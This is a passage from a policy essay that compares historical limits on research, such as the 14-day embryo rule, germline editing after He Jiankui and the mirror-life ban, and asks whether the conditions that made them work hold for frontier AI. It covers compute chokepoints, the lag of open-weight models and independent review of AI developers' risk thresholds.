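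Even so, the symbol benefited researchers by helping to make their work on younger embryos acceptable. A companion briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites an estimate that British patients donated more than 108,000 embryos to research between 1990 and 2019.

The limit began to matter in 2016, when teams at the University of Cambridge and the Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, or 14 by some accounts. The British scientists would have committed a crime by going much further. The Americans had no such law, but *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both teams stopped in time to respect the international norm. This is good evidence that scientists will sometimes keep to a limit without a legal penalty, although an American team that ignored it might have had trouble publishing its results or winning its next grant.

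Later experiments fit the same pattern. Reviews for the Nuffield Council found no study that had gone past 14 days, even in places where this might be legal. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, every published report emphasises the point at which the researchers stopped. Published papers cannot rule out a secret experiment, but the main reward for growing an embryo to 15 days would be a scientific paper, which would reveal the breach.

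It is also unclear how far past day 14 anyone could have grown human embryos. Monkey embryos have survived for about 27 days in the laboratory, but human embryos develop differently, and the longest human cultures did not reproduce every feature of normal growth. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, however, scientists now destroy embryos at day 14 because of the law and no longer because of technical limits. If so, the rule has restrained researchers for at most ten years, and only in the few laboratories able to grow embryos that long.

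The rule may also discourage research that it allows. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports a longer limit, says projects that come anywhere near day 14 have more trouble getting permission and funding.

Some scientists instead study structures grown from stem cells that imitate parts of an embryo. In June 2026 a Chinese team reported a model of the flat disc of cells that gives rise to the organs. China Daily's *Chinese researchers develop world-first human embryo model for organ growth* (2026) presents such models as the only ethical way to study days 14 to 21 of development, because international guidelines rule out using real embryos. The 14-day rule does not cover the models. Under the 2025 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a committee must review any project growing an organised three-dimensional model, and researchers must say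 in advance when they will stop. *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* adds that nobody may put a model into a womb or try to grow it to viability in an artificial one.

The Nuffield Council doubts that embryo models will ever replace embryos, because scientists have to check the models against real embryos. Scientists likewise had to check reprogrammed stem cells against embryonic ones. As the models improve, it will also become harder to explain why the law protects embryos but not close copies of them.

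### Moving the limit to 28 days

Since 2016, at least one article a year has proposed moving the 14-day limit. The most important change came in May 2021, when the ISSCR removed the growth of embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) explains that most of the working group favoured a longer limit and that all its members eventually agreed to drop the blanket prohibition.

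The society asked national academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions before any longer experiments began. If a country's public broadly supported the experiments and its law allowed them, a specialist committee could consider each proposal. The committee would have to check that the question justified the extra days and that the scientists used as few embryos as possible.

The working group also recorded reasons to wait. Scientists had only just gained access to the second week of development and still had much to learn from it, and they owed the public an account of what the original compromise had achieved. In *Weekly reads* (2025), a long-standing member of the society complained that the society had dropped the limit without a clear replacement, which seemed "unnecessarily risky". Case-by-case review does lose the main advantage of Warnock's number, which let an inspector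 tell from two dates whether an experiment broke the rules.

Later proposals returned to a fixed number. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the British limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In 2025 *Human embryo research*, by De Los Angeles, Benvenisty and colleagues in *Nature*, set out a plan for reaching 28 days. The choice is practical because scientists can study tissue from miscarriages and terminations from about day 28. The new limit would cover the gap before then, when the heart and the nervous system begin to form.

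In December 2026 the Nuffield Council recommended a 30-day limit, after a consultation that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. In 2017 it had seen no strong reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments. Smajdor objects that the public heard about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain from the change, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, welcomed the proposal. He co-wrote the 28-day plan and had reviewed one of the council's briefings, which partly supports Smajdor's complaint, although few people outside the field could have checked the science.

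The British limit will stay at 14 days unless Parliament changes it. The scientists who wanted to go further have spent a decade asking for permission, which counts in the rule's favour. But a limit of 28 or 30 days would again be longer than scientists have grown human embryos in the lab, so it would hardly restrict them until their methods caught up. They would then probably ask for another extension.

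### The first edited babies

In April 2015 a Chinese team reported editing a gene in human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers declared that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use.

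Laboratory research could continue. For example, researchers at the University of Cambridge have blocked the gene *NANOG* in very early embryos and found that the cells that normally form the body failed to develop.

The summit made clear what scientists should not do but left open who would decide when society had agreed. In 2017 the US National Academies said in a report that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford universities, treated this as support for his own plans.

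He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He edited their embryos to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The medical case was very weak, because clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father from passing on the virus. In one of the twins, the editing changed only one of the gene's two copies, which would give her little protection.

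Several American scientists knew something about the project. Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard about it early in 2018 and later said he had told He Jiankui it was reckless. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, urged him to get ethical approval. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy that April and objected by email. None of them went public. Stanford later cleared its scientists of misconduct. The summit had issued a statement but created no office to enforce it, so a worried colleague had no obvious place to report a plan in another country.

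The news broke in November 2018, just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. He Jiankui seems to have expected praise, but scientists around the world condemned him and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally and found that they had forged ethical approval documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan (about $430,000), and gave his colleagues lighter sentences. Chinese rules already barred clinics from using edited embryos, but no criminal law directly covered the practice. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo there has been punishable by up to seven years in prison.

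International bodies responded with advice. The World Health Organization appointed an 18-member committee, which published recommendations in 2021, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. That year the ISSCR moved the clinical use of edited embryos from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted", which some critics saw as a step toward allowing it. The new label is arguably more accurate, because the original objection was partly about safety, which can improve. But it also gives investors reason to think the ban may be temporary.

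In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced plans to edit embryos for implantation, but the health ministry called this premature and no resulting birth has been reported. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on such editing. Their members treat existing patients by editing cells that are not passed on to children, and another scandal over edited babies could damage that work.

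Some entrepreneurs have instead started companies to pursue embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether it can prevent inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have similar aims. Preventive says it will not proceed to births unless research shows the method to be safe. These companies can legally work on embryos in parts of the United States, so they have not broken the 2015 consensus, but they are paying for research that would make that consensus easier to abandon.

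At the start of 2026, the law still blocked pregnancies with edited embryos in Britain, China and the United States. The American barrier is the least secure because Congress has to renew it every year. It is a clause in the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials involving such embryos. A company could also look for a country with no rule at all.

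### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and short pieces of DNA. A few scientists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, hoped eventually to build a whole mirror bacterium.

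In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect one. The natural enemies that control ordinary bacteria might not affect it either. In the worst case it could spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants, with no way to remove it. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade and a lot of money. They asked funders to refuse to support the goal unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe.

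They also wanted to protect research on mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. Nor did they want to stop work on synthetic cells made from ordinary molecules. The scientists at Asilomar had tried to make a whole field safe with barriers, whereas the mirror-life researchers gave up one goal and left the rest of their field almost untouched.

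Some researchers objected that the danger was too distant and speculative to justify a prohibition, and that the alarm could scare funders away from harmless chemistry. Others doubted that a mirror bacterium could find enough food in a world where most biological molecules have the opposite handedness. Proponents of the ban answered that some nutrients have no handedness. Nobody can settle this by experiment without making the organism, so the case for the ban depends on biological reasoning, as the first recombinant DNA rules did. The early fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated, but the precautions did little lasting harm, and giving up mirror bacteria would do even less.

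It is harder to decide how far towards a mirror organism scientists should go. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, they discussed limits on the steps leading to one. The most difficult case is a mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins. It could be very useful for producing drugs, but it is also one of the main parts a mirror cell would need. The US National Academies were also reviewing the security issues raised by mirror life, according to *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025).

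In July 2026, nineteen months after the warning, the U.S. Government barred federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms" in a footnote to its policy on high-risk research. The footnote does not mention mirror molecules or ribosomes, so most of the chemistry that the scientists wanted to protect should still be eligible for funding. Funding agencies will have to decide when a project on components comes too close to creating an organism. Laboratories without federal money could legally carry on, as could those abroad, although the policy encourages other countries to stop such research too.

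### What made the limits easier or harder to keep

| | Embryos past 14 days | Edited babies | Mirror organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A date that anyone can check | A clear act, but vague conditions for allowing it | A clear end point, but no agreed place to stop on the way |
| Legal force | A crime in Britain, a norm in the United States | Weak in China in 2018, criminal law since 2021 | No US federal money |
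| Distance when scientists or officials drew the line | Eight or nine days beyond the longest cultures | Within reach of a well-equipped team | At least a decade |
| Value of what lies beyond | Knowledge, mainly useful if published | Children for parents, profits for companies | Little that mirror molecules could not provide |

He Jiankui could hardly have thought that society had agreed to his experiment, so the limit's lack of clarity does not explain why he crossed it. It mattered more beforehand, when colleagues who heard about his plan could tell themselves that a Chinese ethics committee might have approved it, whereas nobody could doubt that growing an embryo for 20 days broke the 14-day rule.

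The law seems to have mattered less than whether scientists needed their peers' approval. The Rockefeller team stopped without a legal threat, probably because it wanted other scientists to accept the work. He Jiankui also wanted recognition, but misjudged how his peers would react. A company that sells edited embryos to parents needs customers and a place to operate, but could do without other scientists' approval. Criminal law therefore matters more for embryo editing than it did for the 14-day rule.

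In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust. The 14-day rule supports their argument in one respect, because a public committee led by a philosopher set the limit and Parliament enforced it. The scientists who met in 2015, by contrast, mainly represented themselves.

Scientists agreed much more easily to limits on work they could not yet do. Embryologists in 1984 and most synthetic biologists in 2024 gave up nothing they could do at the time, while the 2015 summit asked scientists to refrain from something that a determined team could attempt within a few years. The mirror-life ban has not yet been tested in that way. As the tools improve, somebody may think of a new reason to want a mirror cell, and the number of people with a stake in the work, now small, may grow.

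The limits also differ in how many breaches they can withstand. If one laboratory grew an embryo for 15 days, the public might trust embryologists less, but the rule could still work. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and governments could still tighten the law afterwards. A single mirror bacterium that escaped and spread could do permanent damage, so the ban on making mirror bacteria would have to succeed in every laboratory able to make one, including those that receive no American money.

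## Which mechanisms worked, and what did they depend on?

A ban on mirror bacteria would have to reach every laboratory, and none of the mechanisms in these cases did. But most changed what researchers did, at least those who worked openly. The table compares the mechanisms on compliance, displacement and danger. The rating in the last column depends mainly on whether anyone can tell what would have happened without the mechanism.

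| Mechanism | Compliance | Displacement | Effect on danger | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | High among people who need grants | Clear for stem cells, unmeasured for pathogens | Unknown | Good on the amount of stem cell research, poor on danger |
| Containment rules | High, with a few known breaches | Small, mostly to places with similar rules | Probably fewer ordinary infections, no test against a serious hazard | Good on compliance, poor on danger |
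| Review boards | High where a grant depended on approval | Little known | A few projects gave up a risky method | Weak, because boards saw few dangerous proposals |
| Prepublication review | High, though voluntary | None known | Probably small | Weak |
| Secrecy | Failed in 1939, high in the United States from mid-1940 | None known | Perhaps a small delay for Germany, but a warning to Soviet physicists | Moderate, and historians disagree |
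| Export control | High among large companies, low among individuals | Some sales went to foreign firms | Slower spread of strong ciphers, and weak ones left in use | Moderate |
| Technical standards | High without compulsion | Little | Depends on whether the standard is strong | Moderate |
| Agreed limits | No known breach on embryo growth, one on edited babies | None known for embryo growth | Unclear | Good for published work only |
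| Safer substitutes | High where the new reactor fuel performed well | Some buyers turned to Russia | Less bomb material for thieves | Strong |
| Paying for other work | Scientists took the grants | Unknown | Perhaps fewer scientists willing to sell their skills | Weak, mainly one survey |

The evidence on whether people complied is much better than the evidence on whether danger fell. Nobody can count the epidemics that a laboratory rule prevented, for example, and people dispute whether weak encryption reduced or increased danger, since it made the NSA's work easier but bank records less safe. Reactor fuel is the exception, because officials can weigh the uranium they remove from a site.

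In these cases, safer substitutes worked best, provided that they performed well and few suppliers still sold the old product. Technical standards were probably the next most effective, because buyers adopted them voluntarily. Paying weapons scientists and reviewing cryptography papers may have helped, but there is too little evidence to tell whether they had modest success or none.

### How much research can a funder stop?

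A funder can withhold only its own money. Suppose it pays for a share s of some restricted kind of research, a fraction c of the researchers it pays comply, and a fraction d of the work they give up moves elsewhere. The total amount of restricted work then falls by

s × c × (1 − d).

If a funder pays for 80 of 100 projects (s = 0.8), and researchers comply on 90 per cent of those (c = 0.9), 72 projects stop. If a quarter of these reappear elsewhere (d = 0.25), 18 come back and restricted work falls by 54 per cent. If the funder pays for only 5 of the 100 projects, the same rates give a fall of about 3 per cent. Tougher enforcement would hardly help in that case, because even perfect compliance with no displacement would stop only those 5.

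Real values of s are hard to find. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on research that gives organisms new functions or removes existing ones. Researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half of them. If the US government paid for three-quarters of that half, s would be about 0.38, and restricted work would fall by about 25 per cent with the same c and d. This estimate is rough because many of these papers describe work that no rule would restrict.

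Displacement also changes over time, so the same rule can look strong at first and weak a few years later. The shortfall in American stem cell papers that Furman and colleagues measured shrank from 59 to 29 per cent within a few years. If s × c was 0.7, an illustrative figure, d rose from about 0.16 to 0.59 as scientists found other money. American states provided $250 million for this research in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues.

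The formula treats a project as equally dangerous wherever it takes place. If work that moves becomes m times as dangerous, perhaps because the new laboratory is less careful, the danger falls by s × c × (1 − d × m). If d is 0.25, the rule has no benefit when m is 4 and increases the danger when m is higher.

Reducing the amount of research also does not always reduce the danger in proportion. It may do so for laboratory accidents, but some discoveries need to be made only once to create the danger. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 20 per cent chance of making such a discovery in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 89 per cent. If a rule stops five of them, the chance that one of the other five succeeds reaches 89 per cent after two years instead of one. The extra year helps only if somebody uses it to prepare a defence.

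The formula also leaves out the benefits of research. It gives the same result whether a scientist switches to a safer method or leaves the field, and it leaves out the loss when nervous researchers abandon harmless work.

### Seven conditions

Seven conditions distinguish the successes from the failures fairly well, although no case clearly met all seven.

Redirection only works if the research depends on something a government can withhold. Research reactors needed fuel and encryption companies needed export licences, but academic cryptographers needed nothing that the NSA could withhold.

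A rule restricting dangerous research depends on someone being able to define the hazard before the work is done. The 14-day rule for embryos meets this condition because it sets the limit in days, which anyone can count. The gain-of-function rules do not, partly because, as CSET found, experiments that add a function use the same procedures as experiments that remove one, and the two often occur together. A rule therefore cannot identify the dangerous work by its technique. A list of pathogens is easier to apply but misses new ones. The 2026 policy, which *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) calls risk-based, can cover new pathogens but requires researchers to forecast the results of their own experiments. The U.S. Government also requires them to consider "epistemic" risks, a term it does not explain.

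Outsiders must also be able to see the work. Embryologists' papers show whether they kept to the 14-day limit, but the Soviet biological weapons programme was secret. Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference and joined its consensus, according to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. They may have known nothing about the programme, and the other participants could not learn from their agreement what the Soviet government was doing.

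A small community with shared norms makes agreement easier. The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments held because the few laboratories involved largely agreed about the risk, or at least respected the people who called for it. But small communities can still fail to agree. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes a dispute among scientists who search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. Around 2005, some of them wanted to start sending messages, but others feared this would attract hostile attention. In 2007 a committee drafted a principle that an international body should decide, but the field never adopted it. Conferences in 2010 and 2015 also ended without agreement.

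Researchers give up a dangerous method more readily when a safer one offers the same benefit. The denser reactor fuel did so for many operators, but the stem cell lines that the US government approved in 2001 did not.

For a restriction to last, commercial and military demand for the restricted part has to be weak. The bans on human cloning lasted because hardly anyone wanted to clone people, while the limits on encryption gave way as businesses moved online. Demand here means what a particular company or government could gain, which may be much less than the benefit to the world. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost of cooling the planet artificially at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, a small fraction of the benefit. But it is not clear who could capture that benefit, and AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show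 people resisting a strong temptation.

Finally, officials have to revise the rules as fast as the field changes. NIH managed this with its recombinant DNA guidelines. But while the government was slowly replacing the 2024 pathogen policy, the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research the 2024 policy would have covered.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet at the same time. Vermeer cites the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet see its effects, and by the time they can, changing it is expensive. A hazard is therefore easiest to define when many people already want the technology. The limit on mirror life came early, while demand was weak, so supporters of the limit had to rely on theory.

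Strong demand is probably the most damaging weakness, because it creates new funders and suppliers and so undermines the other conditions. But supply controls and a good substitute overcame it at many research reactors.

### What other comparisons found

Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four criteria, which are whether each posed a security risk, had both military and civilian uses, had high barriers to entry, and depended on physical resources that someone could control. Nuclear technology met all four, and only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, although dozens could have. Encryption also posed a security risk, but it had low barriers to entry and didn't depend on physical resources that anyone could control. Vermeer considers its history a cautionary tale.

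Vermeer's account largely agrees with the conditions above but gives more weight to consensus. Vermeer argues that encryption policy worked at first because the NSA had won over academics and companies, and failed when that agreement collapsed. Consensus explains why researchers accepted voluntary review of their papers, but it explains the export rules less well. Large companies obeyed those rules for years while lobbying against them, so licensing seems to have mattered more than agreement.

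Vermeer also treats weapons as a separate subject, and so classes genetic engineering as having no dual use. The Asilomar organisers made the same separation, which leaves out the Soviet weapons programme, the worst known failure of control in the field. The study also defines failure narrowly, as a bad outcome that results from breaking the rules. That definition would exclude the weak "export-grade" ciphers, which did harm because programmers had followed the rules, though Vermeer does count them among the policy's drawbacks.

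AI Impacts studied geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In these cases social norms restrained people most strongly when enforceable rules backed them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. The cases also show that one respected scientist can have a large influence. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006, and two years later the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

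AI Impacts also describes two effects that the seven conditions miss. People blame regulators who approve something harmful but rarely those who refuse something good, so regulators tend to be cautious. Limits on using a technology also slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as more were built until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reversed the trend. AI Impacts thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken", partly because less nuclear power has meant more deaths from other sources of energy. If so, a restriction can change a technology as intended and still do harm.

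Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, points to factors that lead scientists and companies to start restraining themselves: small fields, respected scientists, a visible risk, the threat of government regulation and the support of gatekeepers such as journals. Customers can be gatekeepers too. When four companies controlled 80 per cent of the market for synthetic DNA, large drug companies used their buying power to make suppliers screen orders. The US health department later issued guidance weaker than either of the industry's own standards, so government involvement did not always strengthen the rules.

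These comparisons are less informative about treaties, which others consider the best model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rates the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for enforceable rules on AI, because both have inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three groups by how useful they are outside weapons, and regulates each group differently. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for two decades.

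But a treaty can have inspectors only if governments are willing to agree to it. Hatz reports an argument that the nuclear treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Sharing civilian technology was part of the bargain. Vermeer judges that the American Atoms for Peace programme, which shared such technology in the 1950s, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced much of the system that later slowed that spread.

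All of these comparisons except Loke's treat controls on physical things as more reliable than controls on knowledge. The wartime record supports this, since a rival who learned how to make a bomb still needed uranium or plutonium and large factories, while one who learned a cipher could use it the same day.

### What a few famous cases can prove

There are about ten well-documented cases of redirected research, but seven conditions that a case can either meet or fail allow 128 combinations. With so few cases, someone could find seven other conditions that fit equally well. Knowing how a case ended also makes it easy to judge a condition generously. Loke, for example, ranks Szilard's campaign for secrecy as one of the two most successful of six efforts, while Grace was much less impressed.

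The choice of cases adds a bias, because AI Impacts deliberately collects successes of restraint. If eight out of ten such successes came from small scientific fields, that would suggest that small fields help, unless eight out of ten failures came from small fields too. AI Impacts has also investigated only three cases, and lists eleven more that it considers plausible, among them airships and dietary laws. Loke was more systematic, scoring 20 candidates before choosing six, but spent only an hour or two on each and calls the scores "highly subjective".

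Famous cases are unusual in other ways. Scientists who quietly drop a dangerous idea leave little trace, and so do governments that successfully hide a forbidden programme. American agencies ran or helped pay for eight of the ten mechanisms in the table, and one of them, NIH, was involved in the rules on recombinant DNA, pathogens and stem cells. The same rule might have very different results in a country where scientists depend less on public grants, or where journalists cannot report an accident.

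The cases are not independent, because Asilomar's apparent success led the organisers of several later meetings to copy it. The people who compare the cases also read one another's work. Loke refers readers to Grace's case studies, and Hatz draws on both Grace and Vermeer. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it would be if each had worked from separate evidence.

In several cases, including recombinant DNA, the feared hazard never appeared. These cases can show whether scientists will follow a rule, but not whether the rule would have protected anyone.

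Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, accepts that we can't rerun history with one thing changed. But analogies can be useful without being close. They provide concepts, such as deterrence, and examples of what to avoid. They can also make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss by showing that serious people once considered something like it. A difference between two technologies can also be informative if it explains why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other.

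Furman and colleagues explain that a policy is easiest to evaluate when it surprises researchers, starts on a clear date and affects one field while leaving a similar one alone. The stem cell rule nearly met these conditions, although scientists had been expecting some kind of decision. Asilomar fell well short because the scientists affected helped write the rules. NIH's 2025 suspension of pathogen projects could provide better evidence, because it began suddenly and affected some grants but not others.

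## Do those conditions hold for frontier AI?

Frontier AI fails four of the seven conditions and does not fully meet the other three. For each condition, the table shows how far frontier AI meets it and the most similar earlier case.

| Condition | Verdict | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Something the research needs and a government can withhold | Partly met | Reactor fuel, which few countries could supply |
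| A hazard someone can define before the work is done | Unmet | Gain-of-function experiments with unpredictable results |
| Work that outsiders can see | Partly met | The American bomb project, which Flerov could detect but not follow |
| A small community with shared norms | Partly met | The fission physicists of 1939, who were also rivals |
| A safer substitute with the same benefit | Unmet | The most powerful reactors, still waiting for new fuel |
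| Weak demand for the restricted part | Unmet | Encryption after businesses moved online |
| Rules that change as fast as the field | Unmet | The 2024 pathogen policy, which took over fourteen months to replace |

### Money and chips

NIH could steer recombinant DNA research because it funded most of that work in the United States. Governments fund very little frontier AI. Stanford University's AI Index put US federal spending on non-military AI research at $1.7 billion in 2022. Capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to the research group Epoch AI.

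Even if the federal figure had since grown tenfold, it would be less than 2 per cent of that capital spending. If s is 0.02 in the funding formula and the illustrative rates are unchanged (c = 0.9 and d = 0.25), conditions on federal grants would reduce restricted AI work by little more than 1 per cent. The comparison is loose, because much of the capital spending buys hardware for serving customers. But the leading companies don't need research grants, so s is close to zero for their work.

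Hardware is a much better chokepoint. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a government could also reach them through the companies that rent out the chips.

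Few developers compete at the very top. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index of general capability, with Google's best model close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

If the US government set conditions on all the compute those five owners hold, s would be 0.71, and restricted work would fall by 48 per cent with the same c and d. This assumes that restricted work is spread across the world's chips in proportion to ownership. The true value of d could also be much higher than 0.25. Most AI compute probably goes to users other than the top frontier companies, so the owners of the remaining 29 per cent might have room for much of the displaced training, and the rules would have to cover them too.

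### How quickly others catch up

Controlling the largest computers delays other developers only until they can get the same result with less computing power. Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long that takes. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers learned in training, and run or modify the models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar comparisons for general ability and cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

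| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, from China | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
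| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar work. All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real lag longer.

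The amount of compute needed for a given capability is also falling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 66 trillion trillion operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model trained with about 5.8 trillion trillion. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148, which is too close to show which is more capable. Epoch labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative, but if it is roughly right, Moonshot needed about one-eleventh of the compute. A rule for training runs above 10 trillion trillion operations would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5.

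In August 2025, Epoch also found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A government that controls chips can therefore delay the most capable models, but it cannot keep any particular capability scarce for long. The delay might be longer than these figures suggest if followers train on the output of frontier models, because slowing the leaders would then slow the followers too.

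### Can anyone define the danger before training?

Developers can name the capabilities that worry them, such as breaking into computers, helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. But they find out what a model can do mainly by testing it after training. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that developers can predict a model's performance reasonably well from the resources they put into training. But they cannot tell from an overall forecast whether the model can carry out a particular attack.

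Defenders and attackers can also use the same skill. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer could hardly teach a model to understand security fixes without also teaching it to recognise the flaws they repair.

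Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold for one hazard, AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met only if progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than, for example, a faster increase in compute.

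This resembles the 14-day rule for embryos but is far harder to apply. In May 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI, judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company already had. In an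 amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Policymakers also cannot easily restrict capability research while leaving safety research alone. The mirror-life researchers could give up creating one organism and continue most of their chemistry research. AI researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models do what people intended, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Some safety work is easier to separate, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting model weights from theft. But a government that wanted to permit all safety research and restrict the rest would have to judge many projects one at a time.

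### What outsiders can see

A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so it is hard to hide. Epoch AI uses company disclosures and analysts' research to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents similar estimates of how much compute five leading developers use. The ownership data are incomplete, but a government able to demand records from chip makers and cloud companies could collect much better data.

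Ideas are harder to see, because a better training method lets a company get more from the same chips without any visible change outside the building. To find out how fast Anthropic was improving its methods and models, METR had to send people inside. They spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

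METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the public could not see most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, but the evidence the public needs to check METR's estimate is often the evidence a competitor would want. Official inspectors could see more than the public, as they do at nuclear sites, but they would need the legal right to enter and enough expertise to recognise an important algorithm.

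### Do AI researchers agree?

Many AI researchers are worried, but they do not agree on what to do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most wanted more research on reducing the risks, but respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

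Three years later, concern had reached the companies' leaders. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whereas nobody at the Asilomar conference ran a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Joliot-Curie refused Szilard's plan in 1939 partly because he doubted that everyone else would keep to it.

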